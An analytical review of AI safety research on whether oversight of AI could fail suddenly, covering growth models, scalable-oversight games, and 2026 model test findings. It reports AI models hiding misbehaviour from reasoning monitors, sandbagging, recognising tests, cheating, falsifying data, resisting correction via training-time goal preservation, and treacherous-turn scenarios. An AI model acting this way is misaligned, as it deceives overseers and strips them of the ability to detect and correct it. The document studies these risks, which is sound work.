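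A commenter on Soares's essay asked why skill at science should arrive together with the determined pursuit of goals, even if both depend on the same kind of reasoning. The industrial revolution gave people enormous amounts of energy without letting them create matter, even though matter and energy are equivalent. Developers might similarly build an AI with superhuman scientific ability long before they build one that resists being switched off.

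A review of the debate, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, also presents the opposite claim, that good values spread further than abilities. If an AI is firmly motivated to be helpful, that motivation can guide it in many new situations. Pessimists reply that the difficulty lies in instilling that motivation, since developers may have instilled a different one that merely led to helpful behaviour in training. The review attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much people will supervise the AI, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

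Even if Soares is right that abilities spread further than values, this would make oversight fail suddenly only if the abilities spread abruptly. If an AI became competent in one new field after another, its values should also begin to fail one field at a time, and developers would have a chance to correct them. If the AI hid the failures, however, the result would be a treacherous turn. Soares expects an abrupt change largely because of the same human example that Yudkowsky uses, so Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky applies here too.

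He also concedes that he expects little further evidence before the turn happens, so people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. He writes that he might change his mind if AI passed certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, but he doesn't name the levels. This makes it hard to count anything that current models do, good or bad, as evidence for or against his view.

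### Checkers with the same blind spot

People can also give up control without any AI resisting them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes how competition and trust lead people to delegate important decisions, which then become too complex or opaque for them to oversee. Other AI systems can do the checking, and can read every line of code that an AI writes, which no human team could do, but people then depend on AI systems that they can't fully check either.

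This dependence grows gradually, so oversight normally weakens gradually too, but faults shared by all the reviewers could make it fail suddenly. If three reviewers each miss one serious fault in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same fault only once in a thousand cases. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three miss it once in ten cases, and adding more copies doesn't help. An upgrade that gave every reviewer the same new weakness would therefore remove most of the protection at once, and the company couldn't tell from the reports, because they would still agree with each other.

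*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives another example of a sudden failure without hostile intent. Large numbers of AI agents competing for resources such as energy or money might exhaust them before people can intervene. The paper proposes automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. These suit this kind of failure because disconnecting the systems from each other stops it. The failure can therefore be very sudden and still be recoverable, if the breakers work and the damage is repairable.

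### When there is no older version to go back to

In an improvement loop, AI systems help build the systems that replace them. Bostrom saw that this could weaken shutdown as a safeguard. An AI might accept its own termination if it expected the developers to give its successor similar goals. It might even fail in a way that misled engineers about the cause and led them to trust the next design more. When he wrote this, an AI could influence its successor only through the people who studied it. AI now writes code and helps generate and grade practice tasks for new models, so it can influence them more directly. It could also pass on a flaw unintentionally, for example by rewarding answers that resemble its own.

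A flaw that each generation of AI systems passes to the next is unlikely to make oversight fail suddenly, because it spreads one generation at a time and human testing may weaken or remove it along the way. The danger comes once someone finds it. Developers who discover a flaw in the fifth generation will want to return to the fourth, but the fourth helped build the fifth, and the third helped build the fourth. Unless they have kept an older system that they have good reason to trust, they won't know how far back to go.

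The loss of human expertise is gradual and works in much the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at finding tumours without AI after several months of using it. People can recover from a decline like that with practice. But once the last people who could do a job have retired and nobody has trained replacements, switching off the AI means that the job doesn't get done, and a failure that would have been hard to reverse could become permanent. Gruetzemacher includes this kind of dependence among his accidental routes to loss of control.

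### The first failure that people can't survive

Engineers usually learn from failures. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in "AGI Ruin" (2022) that they can't do this with an AI powerful enough to take over, because the methods for controlling it have to work on what he calls the first critical try. Earlier tests all take place while the AI is too weak for a failure to be fatal, so a control method could pass many of them without being tested under the conditions where people need it most.

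Paul Christiano agreed that developers must succeed on the first critical try, but he thought they could still learn from earlier failures. Aircraft engineers learn a great deal by bending wings until they break, with nobody on board. AI developers can likewise put weaker models in staged situations where misbehaviour seems to benefit the model, and see what they do. This is a good answer as long as the models can't tell the staged situations from real ones, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that leading models now regularly recognise when they are being tested.

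The first-try problem explains why people might be confident just before oversight suddenly fails, but something else would have to cause the failure. People also have some influence over when the first critical try comes. An AI with fewer permissions can do less damage when a control method fails. Gruetzemacher argues that better security, including physical means of shutting systems down, could make some failures extremely hard to reverse instead of impossible. If he is right, people could postpone the first critical try even while AI kept improving.

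### With and without an explosion, with and without a cliff

The table gives one possible scenario for each combination of the two hypotheses.

| | Control cliff | No control cliff |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability explosion** | A company automates its research and makes five years of progress in six months. Copies of one model do the research and also check it. One new generation is the first that could successfully resist correction, and it does. The staff don't know which earlier version they can trust. | Research runs ten times faster, but the company trains each model only after its staff have finished testing the last one. The tests catch slightly less each time. When the results become worrying, the company stops for two months, improves the tests and continues. |
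| **No capability explosion** | AI improves at a steady pace for ten years. Electricity companies hand control of the grid to AI agents from one supplier and stop training human operators. After a routine upgrade, the agents no longer accept corrections, and nobody remains who can run the grid by hand. | Over thirty years, companies, courts and ministries hand one kind of decision after another to AI. No single upgrade makes much difference. Voters may take some of the decisions back, or they may find that they no longer have enough influence to do so. |

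The bottom-right scenario, which involves neither a capability explosion nor a sudden loss of control, could still end as badly as any of the others because gradual disempowerment may be permanent.

An explosion would probably make a cliff more likely. AI would take charge of more of the work of building and checking new models, and competition might leave developers little time to keep trusted older systems or train people to work without AI. But slower progress wouldn't necessarily give people more warning. In the electricity scenario, they have ten years to prepare but see no reason to until the final upgrade. In the scenario with an explosion but no cliff, they have only months, but they can see from each round of tests that oversight is getting worse while there is still time to act.

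## Can oversight keep pace with accelerating AI?

Most arguments for a control cliff are verbal, so they can't show how fast oversight would have to improve to avoid one. In 2026 several researchers modeled the problem mathematically, and their results depend heavily on whether people can trust the AI systems that help with oversight.

### The gap between capability and control

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, begin with a subtraction:

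G = C_AI − C_control

C_AI is the capability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences. C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, restrict and interrupt those systems. If capability grows faster than control, the gap between them, G, widens.

Suppose a company changes its AI agents every four weeks but needs ten weeks to test each change and adapt its safeguards. Unless it holds changes back, its agents will always be running with some that nobody has finished testing, and the old safeguards may not cover the new behaviour. Sienicki and Sienicki call this control lag.

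Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that the formula can do little. Capability and control have no common scale, so it can be unclear even whether the gap is widening or narrowing. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while control rises from 5 to 60, the gap grows from 5 to 40, but control improves from 50% of capability to 60%. A single total for control can also hide a missing safeguard, since excellent monitoring is little use if nobody has the authority to act on it. Sienicki and Sienicki allow for a critical gap at which safeguards stop being adequate, but they give no number for it. A widening gap may be safe until it reaches that point, and a gap already past it may still be dangerous even as it narrows.

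The formula also doesn't model what produces control. AI can write monitoring software and test other models, so the growth that raises capability could also raise control. Finding out which rises faster requires a separate growth equation for control.

### A race between two growth equations

Li and colleagues supply one. They assume that AI does all the research, and that developers assign a fixed share θ (theta) of this automated workforce to oversight and the rest to capability:

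dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · [(1−θ)kA]^λ

dS/dt = c_S · S^(1−β_S) · [θkA]^λ_S

The first line is the growth equation for AI software, with a smaller workforce. In the second, S is the quality of oversight, λ_S measures how strongly extra labour speeds up oversight research, and β_S measures how quickly that research gets harder. Both lines contain A because better AI provides more labour for improving either software or oversight.

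Suppose oversight has kept pace so far, with S a fixed fraction of A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and that of S is proportional to A^(λ_S−β_S). If λ_S−β_S is smaller than λ−β, oversight must fall behind as A rises. If it is larger, oversight pulls ahead, and if the two are equal, the ratio S/A settles at a constant.

The table shows the results if λ−β is 0.39, as in Chan and colleagues' example. The oversight values are invented because nobody has measured them.

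| λ_S | β_S | λ_S − β_S | Where S/A ends up | Long-run change in S/A each time A doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | infinity | +27% |
| 1.0 | 0.61 | 0.39 | a constant | none |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | zero | −15% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | zero | −50% |

In the first three rows, oversight keeps improving without limit, even where it falls behind capability. In the last row, it stops at a finite level because λ_S is below 0.39. Capability goes through its remaining doublings so quickly that the extra labour has too little time to improve oversight much.

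The share θ appears nowhere in the table. A larger share speeds up oversight research by one constant factor and slows capability by another, but in the third row each doubling of capability still sets oversight back by 15%. Raising θ from 5% to 10% there would offset about six doublings. In Chan and colleagues' example, which has no delays, the 11th to 16th doublings together take about a month. So the larger share changes the dates and the size of the ratio at each date, but the ratio still goes to zero.

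The exception is the second row, where the exponents are equal. Neither side gains on the other in the long run, so the final ratio depends on the constants. Raising θ from 5% to 10% would make that ratio about 3.5 times as high.

Safety budgets can still matter. The theorem describes what happens as A approaches infinity, and real progress will stop well short of that. Before then, spending a larger share on safety could keep oversight adequate for as long as people need it. Li and colleagues say they haven't shown fixed safety spending to be useless, and they treat it as an assumption that S/A measures whether oversight is adequate. That assumption could fail, since a simple safeguard might work against a far more capable system, or an elaborate one might fail against a system of equal capability.

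Their equations do not produce a sudden loss of control. If oversight falls behind, it does so by the same percentage with every doubling in the long run. A sudden failure would require an added condition, such as a minimum ratio below which oversight stops working. The equations also rest on the assumption that every AI researcher assigned to oversight works honestly.

### When the monitors depend on trustworthy AI

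In August 2026, EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a model that drops the assumption of honest work. It divides the labour that builds future AI, task by task, into cooperative work, which tends to produce systems that people can oversee and correct, and uncooperative work, which tends to produce systems that resist oversight and correction. An AI system that misbehaves on 5% of its tasks therefore contributes 5% of its work to the uncooperative pool.

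The pools and the monitoring develop together:

1. People and cooperative AI sometimes produce uncooperative AI by accident. EleutherAI calls this leakage and estimates it at about 6% of what they produce.
2. Uncooperative work also reproduces itself, for instance by shaping the training of later models. EleutherAI's central assumption is that it does so exactly as well as cooperative work.
3. People and cooperative AI build monitoring methods (m), while uncooperative AI builds ways to evade them. New kinds of failure also appear as automation grows, even if nobody is hiding anything. Both add to a stock of evasion (e), and monitors cover a share m/(m+e) of all misbehaviour.
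4. Developers fix part of what the monitors find. A fix may block the uncooperative work or turn it into cooperative work.

If the share of uncooperative AI systems grows, fewer systems build monitors and more build ways to evade them. The monitors then cover less and fixes become less effective, so the uncooperative share grows further. The same loop can work in people's favour, because a smaller uncooperative share makes it easier to improve monitoring.

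In the long run, when human labour has become negligible, the uncooperative share q moves towards

(1 − f) · [0.062(1 − q) + p·q] / T

Here f is the share of uncooperative work that fixes stop, p is how well uncooperative work reproduces itself compared with cooperative work, and T is total output. With EleutherAI's central values, q settles at about 25%. Suppose there are 100 units of AI labour, 25 of them uncooperative. The 75 cooperative units produce about 4.7 uncooperative units and the 25 uncooperative units reproduce themselves, for a total of 29.7 uncooperative units. At this point monitors cover about 34% of misbehaviour, and fixes stop 19% of the uncooperative work, leaving 24 units. Some fixes destroy work outright, so total output is 96 units and the uncooperative share is still 25%.

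The inputs are rough. OpenAI's monitoring of its models and Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini suggested that developers observe misbehaviour in 1% to 5% of cases. EleutherAI took 2.5% as the observed rate and guessed that monitors catch half of all misbehaviour, so it started the uncooperative share at 5%. It estimated the speed of fixes from five of Anthropic's model reports, in which scores for known misbehaviour halved about every four months. For self-propagation, it had only theoretical arguments to go on.

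EleutherAI counts any share above 10% as high risk, and only 35% of its sampled futures avoid that. In the central case, any one of three changes would be enough to leave the high-risk range: halving leakage, tripling investment in monitoring relative to AI development, or fixing known problems six times as fast. Even extremely fast fixes couldn't get the share much below 8%, because developers can't fix problems that the monitors don't find.

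The model's weakest assumption is that all of today's misbehaviour reproduces itself, when almost none of it does. EleutherAI expects this to change, but if only a tenth of misbehaviour were self-propagating, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5% instead of 25%. David Johnston, the main author, is right not to put much weight on the model's output as a prediction, as he writes in a companion essay, *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*. The feedback between monitoring and cooperation is more interesting than the 25% figure because it makes a tipping point possible.

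### A tipping point, but a slow fall

According to the same essay, uncooperative work would need to get only 3% to 4% better at reproducing itself to tip the system into full takeover. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a guide for general readers, also warns that small changes have this effect. Solving the published equations with the central values for everything except self-propagation shows how the system behaves near that tipping point.

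| Self-propagation of uncooperative work (cooperative work = 1) | Where the uncooperative share settles if it starts at 5% | Share above which it rises to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10% | none |
| 1.00 | 25% | 93% |
| 1.02 | 30% | 73% |
| 1.03 | 35% | 61% |
| 1.04 | 100% | any share |

In the three middle rows, the system has two stable states. A system that starts mostly cooperative stays that way, while one that starts almost entirely uncooperative becomes completely uncooperative. As uncooperative work gets better at reproducing itself, the lower stable state and the tipping point move towards each other. They meet and disappear between 1.03 and 1.04, after which every starting point leads to takeover.

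This closely fits half of the definition of a control cliff, because a tiny rise in one ability of AI systems changes the eventual outcome from a mostly cooperative workforce to a wholly uncooperative one. In Li and colleagues' race, by contrast, a slightly smaller exponent only makes the ratio decline slightly faster.

But the fall itself is gradual. With self-propagation at 1.04 and AI labour doubling every five months, the share would take more than a century to rise from 30% to nearly 100%, which is longer than any real growth could last. Even at 1.20, it would take four or five years to rise from 10% to 50%. EleutherAI describes failure in its model as "generally smooth, but not necessarily slow". Less favourable values for leakage and monitoring can make it much faster. Among the sampled futures that end above 20%, half pass that level within about 1.4 years of when AI contributes as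 much to AI development as people do, and the fastest quarter pass it within about five months.

In the model, the fall can also be reversed, even at a late stage. If developers noticed the problem when uncooperative systems did 50% of the work and brought self-propagation back down from 1.04 to 1.00, that share would drift back to 25%. In the equations, this remedy works until the share reaches 93%. The real point of no return would probably come much earlier, because a large uncooperative pool could sabotage or take over cooperative work, which the model leaves out. EleutherAI considers its equations unreliable once the uncooperative pool is large, and most of the tipping points in the table lie in that range.

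The model can produce an abrupt failure if leakage suddenly jumps. To represent the scenario "AI 2027", in which one generation of AI turns against its developers, EleutherAI raised leakage to 90%, and almost all AI labour became uncooperative. Holding the uncooperative share to just over 10% would then take a thirtyfold increase in both monitoring and the speed of fixes. The change in outcome would be both large and sudden, but the equations don't explain why leakage would jump. That explanation would have to come from elsewhere, such as Bostrom's treacherous turn or Soares's sharp left turn.

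A sudden jump might be easy to notice. In the model, new uncooperative systems need time to develop methods of evasion, so observed misbehaviour rises sharply before it becomes hidden. This is less reassuring about an AI that already knows how to hide when it arrives. Gradual failure is harder to recognise in the model. The chance of staying below the 10% line rises from 35% to 60% if observed misbehaviour is no higher than today when AI's contribution matches that of people, and falls to 29% if it is higher. But for every good sampled future there is a bad one in which observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points indefinitely, so a clean record never proves that a development path is safe.

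### What slowing down would change

In Li and colleagues' model, diverting a fixed share of AI labour away from capability only postpones runaway growth. If 20% of the workforce did something else, the 19 months in Chan and colleagues' example would become about 26. To prevent runaway growth, the diverted share has to keep rising as AI improves:

| AI capability compared with today | Share diverted from capability research |
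|---|---|
| 10 times | 47% |
| 100 times | 72% |
| 1,000 times | 85% |

Under this schedule, capability grows exponentially, and under a steeper one it grows even more slowly. A company that followed the schedule would eventually have almost all of its AI workforce doing work other than improving AI, while its competitors would have strong reasons not to do the same.

Even then, oversight might not keep up. Li and colleagues construct a case in which all the diverted labour goes to oversight, but oversight research gets harder very quickly (λ_S is 1 and β_S is 2). If capability and oversight both start at 1, oversight has improved only 13-fold by the time capability has improved 100-fold, although 90% of the workforce is then working on oversight. When capability has improved 10,000-fold, oversight has improved 140-fold, with 99% of the workforce working on it. Ending runaway growth therefore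 doesn't guarantee adequate oversight.

In EleutherAI's model, slowing the growth of AI labour does not change the final uncooperative share, because leakage, monitoring and evasion all depend on the amount of AI labour, not on elapsed time. If AI labour takes twice as long to double, the monitors also take twice as long to improve, and the system follows the same path at half the speed.

This result assumes that nothing important runs on calendar time, but parliaments, courts and security inspectors do, as do experiments on people's behaviour and the training of staff who could take over if an AI system had to be switched off. If AI labour doubled half as often, all of these would have twice as long to respond to each doubling. Slower change would also help with control lag, because a company that needs ten weeks to test a change can finish before the next one if changes come every twelve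 weeks, but not if they come every four. Pacing makes sense if much of oversight depends on work that runs on calendar time, but less sense if most of it will come from AI systems that have to improve first.

### Six weeks, or two to three days?

Anthropic's delay in training its next model is the clearest practical test of these ideas. In an essay of 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

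StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Research can continue with existing models while a training run is postponed.

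Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for AI research. Amodei wants all AI companies to wait 60 to 90 days, and describes the rule as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

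Still, the 14-day wait achieves far more than the six-week delay in these estimates, probably because it applies to every new model, whereas the delay happens once. In Li and colleagues' equation with a three-month deployment delay, adding 14 days lengthens the eventual doubling time of log A from 6.4 months to 7.3, and adding 60 days lengthens it to 10.6. None of these figures is a reliable forecast, and the estimates for Anthropic's two measures come from the same group's modelling, so they don't confirm each other. But they all suggest a short wait has to recur to have much effect.

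Counting days also leaves out part of the delay's purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect the weights properly, the model may be safer even if it arrives almost when it would have anyway. In the equations, moving 100 people to alignment work raises the share spent on oversight and could reduce leakage if the work succeeds. These benefits depend on what the staff achieve, but they could outlast the delay and don't require AI in general to slow down.

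### The case for pacing and the case against it

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control AI. The signatories argue that society may need more time for security measures and stronger oversight, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. He also wants a legal limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, one of several principles that Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

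The main argument against pacing is that others may not follow. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a company slows down alone for longer than its lead, a competitor will overtake it, and that competitor may be less careful. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI has echoed the call for guardrails. OpenAI's support helps with competition inside the United States but not with competition from China. Slowing down also delays any benefits from AI. For these reasons, Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

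The measures so far fall well short of Amodei's own standard. The modelled delays add up to weeks, and even a 60-day wait would gain about four months of the year or two he hopes for. A defender could reasonably reply that the measures are a first step, and that a company that has shown it can wait is in a better position to ask others to do the same, but this depends on the others agreeing.

Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same competition. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and governments to use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China were determined to race, he would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead. His group had earlier proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

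Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. Lifland reads Amodei as thinking that the right choices within the United States could make the risks very small. Lifland doubts that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. If he is right, the American lead over China is much too short for that work, and only an international agreement could provide enough time.

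## What does the evidence show about how oversight weakens?

Oversight might weaken a little with each gain in AI capability, or it might hold steady up to a threshold and then drop. Experiments, expert interviews and incidents from 2025 and 2026 show that parts of it are already weakening. It is less clear whether the decline is gradual or sudden, partly because several of the most important measurements compare only two models.

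### Weak overseers against stronger opponents

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) set language models against one another in four games. In each game, an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent that is trying to get past it. The researchers paired many models to see how the result depended on each side's general ability, which they measured using Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between models' answers.

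They gave each model a rating for each role in each game, using the Elo system from chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G is the overseer's rating at the game and E_H is the opponent's. If the ratings are equal, the overseer wins half the time. An overseer 100 points behind wins 36% of the time, one 400 points behind wins 9%, and one 800 points behind wins 1%.

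The table shows the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | What greater general ability does | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly the enemy | Helps both sides, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Helps the judge but not the debaters | 51.7% |
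| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | Helps both sides, opponents more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Helps overseers, hardly helps opponents | 9.4% |

The result for Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

The Elo formula always gives a smooth curve, so the experiments could not have shown a sudden drop, and the smooth fall in success as the gap widens is not evidence that oversight weakens gradually. The experiments did measure how quickly skill at each game rises with general ability, and a fast rise can make the curve very steep. If an opponent gained five points of game skill for each point of general ability, a rise of only 100 points in its general ability would cut the overseer's chance of success from 50% to 5%, with little warning for people tracking the opponent's general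 ability.

The decline in oversight may also start late. Engels and colleagues expected that a model below some minimum ability could not play a game properly, and they saw this in a simple counting game, where performance stayed flat up to the minimum and then climbed. If the skills needed to defeat oversight behave like this, tests on models below the minimum would show no decline.

The games also differ greatly from real oversight. The opponents were deceptive only because they were instructed to be, and in Wargames another language model decided whether the AI had escaped. In Backdoor Code, more capable opponents were better at writing hidden faults that worked, but their working faults were no harder to spot. So part of the apparent decline in oversight in that game comes from the opponents' better programming.

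The estimates in the table already allow for intermediate overseers, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Suppose that game skill rises point for point with general ability, and that overseers are 500 points better at the game than opponents of equal general ability. An overseer would then win half the time against an opponent with 500 points more general ability. With one intermediate model, there are two easier games, each with an 81% chance of success, and the chance of winning both is 65%. A second intermediate model raises this to 66%, but a third lowers it, because the overseers must win every game and each added model adds another game.

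Engels and colleagues also calculate what happens if developers have to repeat the whole exercise. If each round carried a 10% risk of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control would fall to 50% after about six and a half rounds. People would keep control until one round went wrong, then lose it all at once. Oversight would not weaken gradually or fail at a threshold, because its quality would be the same in every round.

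### What today's oversight relies on

In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Loss of Oversight*, the broadest study of how oversight weakens. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-governmental organisations and universities, and reviewed the research literature. They define oversight as auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards.

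They concluded that current methods depend on features of today's AI systems that may not last. One is that models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a chain of thought that developers can read. The table lists the main features. The last column gives a judgement about the likely shape of the decline, based on how each feature could disappear.

| Feature of today's systems | What it makes possible | What could weaken it | Likely shape |
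|---|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning | Spotting bad intentions as well as bad actions | More capable models that need to write less, or designs that reason without text | Slope from better models, threshold from a new design |
| Similar behaviour in tests and in real use | Auditing before release | Models that recognise tests | Slope |
| Memories and messages in text | Investigating incidents and following groups of agents | Memory that people can't read, or weights that keep changing during use | Threshold |
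| Internal workings that people can partly interpret | Checking a model without relying on what it writes | Concepts that have no human equivalent | Slope |
| Harmful actions that look harmful | Monitoring actions alone | Sabotage that resembles an honest mistake | Slope |

Taylor and colleagues identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade and rated the likelihood and severity of each. They used their own judgement, informed by the interviews, rather than averaging the experts' answers. In Taylor's summary, "likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. That deadline has no fixed date, but it could be close, since the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

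Some erosion of oversight is more likely than any single problem on the list. If five of the problems were independent and each had a 55% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be 98%. They probably aren't independent, because one change in how developers train or build models could cause several of them. This makes it less likely that at least one problem will occur, but more likely that several safeguards would fail together. Taylor recommends finding out which monitoring methods share weaknesses, which would help show how large a sudden failure could be.

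Taylor's personal view is that oversight is currently decent. People can usually catch models that deliberately do bad things, sometimes because the models admit it. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* also concludes that existing methods largely work well, but it warns that developers don't routinely track many of the features in the table, so some of the loss could go unnoticed.

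The experts disagreed about whether models that reason without text will replace today's. This disagreement matters most for the risk of a control cliff, because a single design decision could remove the best source of evidence about what a model is trying to do. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that such designs could "rapidly" make models much harder to monitor. A developer could reverse the loss by returning to the older design, but that would be a hard choice if the new models were much better and competitors were already using them.

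Smaller changes in training may do little harm at first. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought during training, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good instead of showing what it is doing. OpenAI saw no clear drop in monitors' ability to use the reasoning, but it expects that enough training of this kind would cause one. Nobody knows how much is enough, or whether the effect would build up gradually.

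### A large fall between two models

Newer evidence comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability, the extent to which a model's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour. Monitors that could also see the model's actions were significantly less effective than with GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of output, according to OpenAI's findings as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

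The table compares the two models. The figures for control over reasoning come from Forkast, and the others from OpenAI.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Control over what its written reasoning contains | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Simulated coding tasks in which its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
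| Attempts to get round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks on forbidden targets planted as a trap | 55.4% | 0% |

A model that can control its reasoning text can leave things out of it. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, the model sometimes wrote much less, and this occasionally let it escape detection. It could also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests, without the monitors detecting it. In most of these tests, OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so the results show that Astra can do these things but not whether it tends to.

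With only two models to compare, the jump from 16.1% to 60.9% could be either a steep but steady rise or a one-off change. Other findings point towards a gradual rise. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, along with its ability to do tasks without writing any reasoning. Tests by AISI suggest that the length of task a model can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

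That growth would take away the monitors' evidence one task at a time. If a model has to write out a plan for some act of sabotage, a monitor can read the plan. Once the model can carry out the same act without writing anything down, the monitor can check only its actions. This loss would be sudden for any single kind of sabotage, but oversight as a whole would weaken gradually, because models would manage easy acts without written plans long before hard ones. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which suggests that evasion may mostly be limited to acts simple enough to need no written reasoning.

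The cause is still unclear. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's greater control did not come from direct grading of its reasoning or from a change in its design, although Forkast reports that the model has a new design that makes its reasoning harder to read. If OpenAI is right, ordinary capability improvements may be enough to weaken this kind of oversight. The company writes that a few more declines of this size would significantly reduce its confidence that its current monitors can detect many forms of misbehaviour.

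### Fewer alarms, or better behaviour?

Astra set off fewer than half as many serious alarms as Sol, but this alone doesn't prove that it behaves better. OpenAI's monitor judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, and Astra's chain of thought reveals less. The numbers would be the same if both models misbehaved equally often and the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and 37% of Astra's.

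The tests that depend on actions are better evidence. An attack on a forbidden target is visible whatever the model writes. Astra made none, while Sol made one in more than half of its attempts. OpenAI also built the warning test after it finished training Astra, so the model could not have been trained on it. The results suggest that Astra really does behave better, at least in situations like these, but its remaining misbehaviour may be harder to find.

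Transformer quotes OpenAI as saying that if the model covertly tried to underperform, which is known as sandbagging, "we would likely be unable to catch it". An OpenAI researcher who works on monitoring said he was very worried that Astra was already underperforming on safety tasks it didn't like. This is a suspicion, and the usual tests can't confirm it or rule it out, because a model that underperforms on purpose gets the same score as one that lacks the ability.

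In other tests, every model that AISI examined for cheating tried to cheat, meaning that it pursued its goal by unintended or unauthorised means. The models didn't reliably admit this when asked, and their reasoning often didn't mention it. So even before a model learns to control its reasoning, reading that reasoning won't catch everything.

### Models that reason about tests and training

Tests before release are useful only if models behave in them much as they would elsewhere. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception before its release and found that Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same level of effort. At maximum effort, Astra's share rose to 50.6%.

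These figures suggest that models are becoming more aware of tests by degrees. Suppose a model behaved well whenever it suspected a test and badly otherwise. If it suspected a test in 41.1% of samples, testers would still see the bad behaviour in most samples, and this share would fall gradually with each later generation. The main uncertainty is that the figures count only suspicions that a model writes down. A model with more control over its reasoning could suspect a test without mentioning it.

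In Apollo's tests, behaviour improved greatly from Sol to Astra. In one simulated research task, Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. But Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, because Astra was so often aware of being in a test and Apollo had only three days.

OpenAI also looks for "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how people will grade, reward or monitor it instead of only about the task. Metagaming became slightly more common during Astra's training, as it had with Sol. It isn't necessarily harmful, since a student who wonders what the examiner wants may still answer honestly. It becomes a problem for oversight when it changes the model's behaviour, because the test then measures how the model behaves under observation.

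On 15 October 2026, Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model occasionally considered, without prompting, how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

Developers normally correct a model by training it further. That works less well if the model chooses its behaviour in training so as to keep its present goals, which could make a loss of control harder to reverse. One model sometimes reasons this way, from apparently good motives, so the reasoning in some theoretical accounts of deceptive AI can arise in practice. A single model isn't enough evidence to tell whether the tendency is growing, or whether it makes further training less effective.

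### What happened in the incidents of 2026

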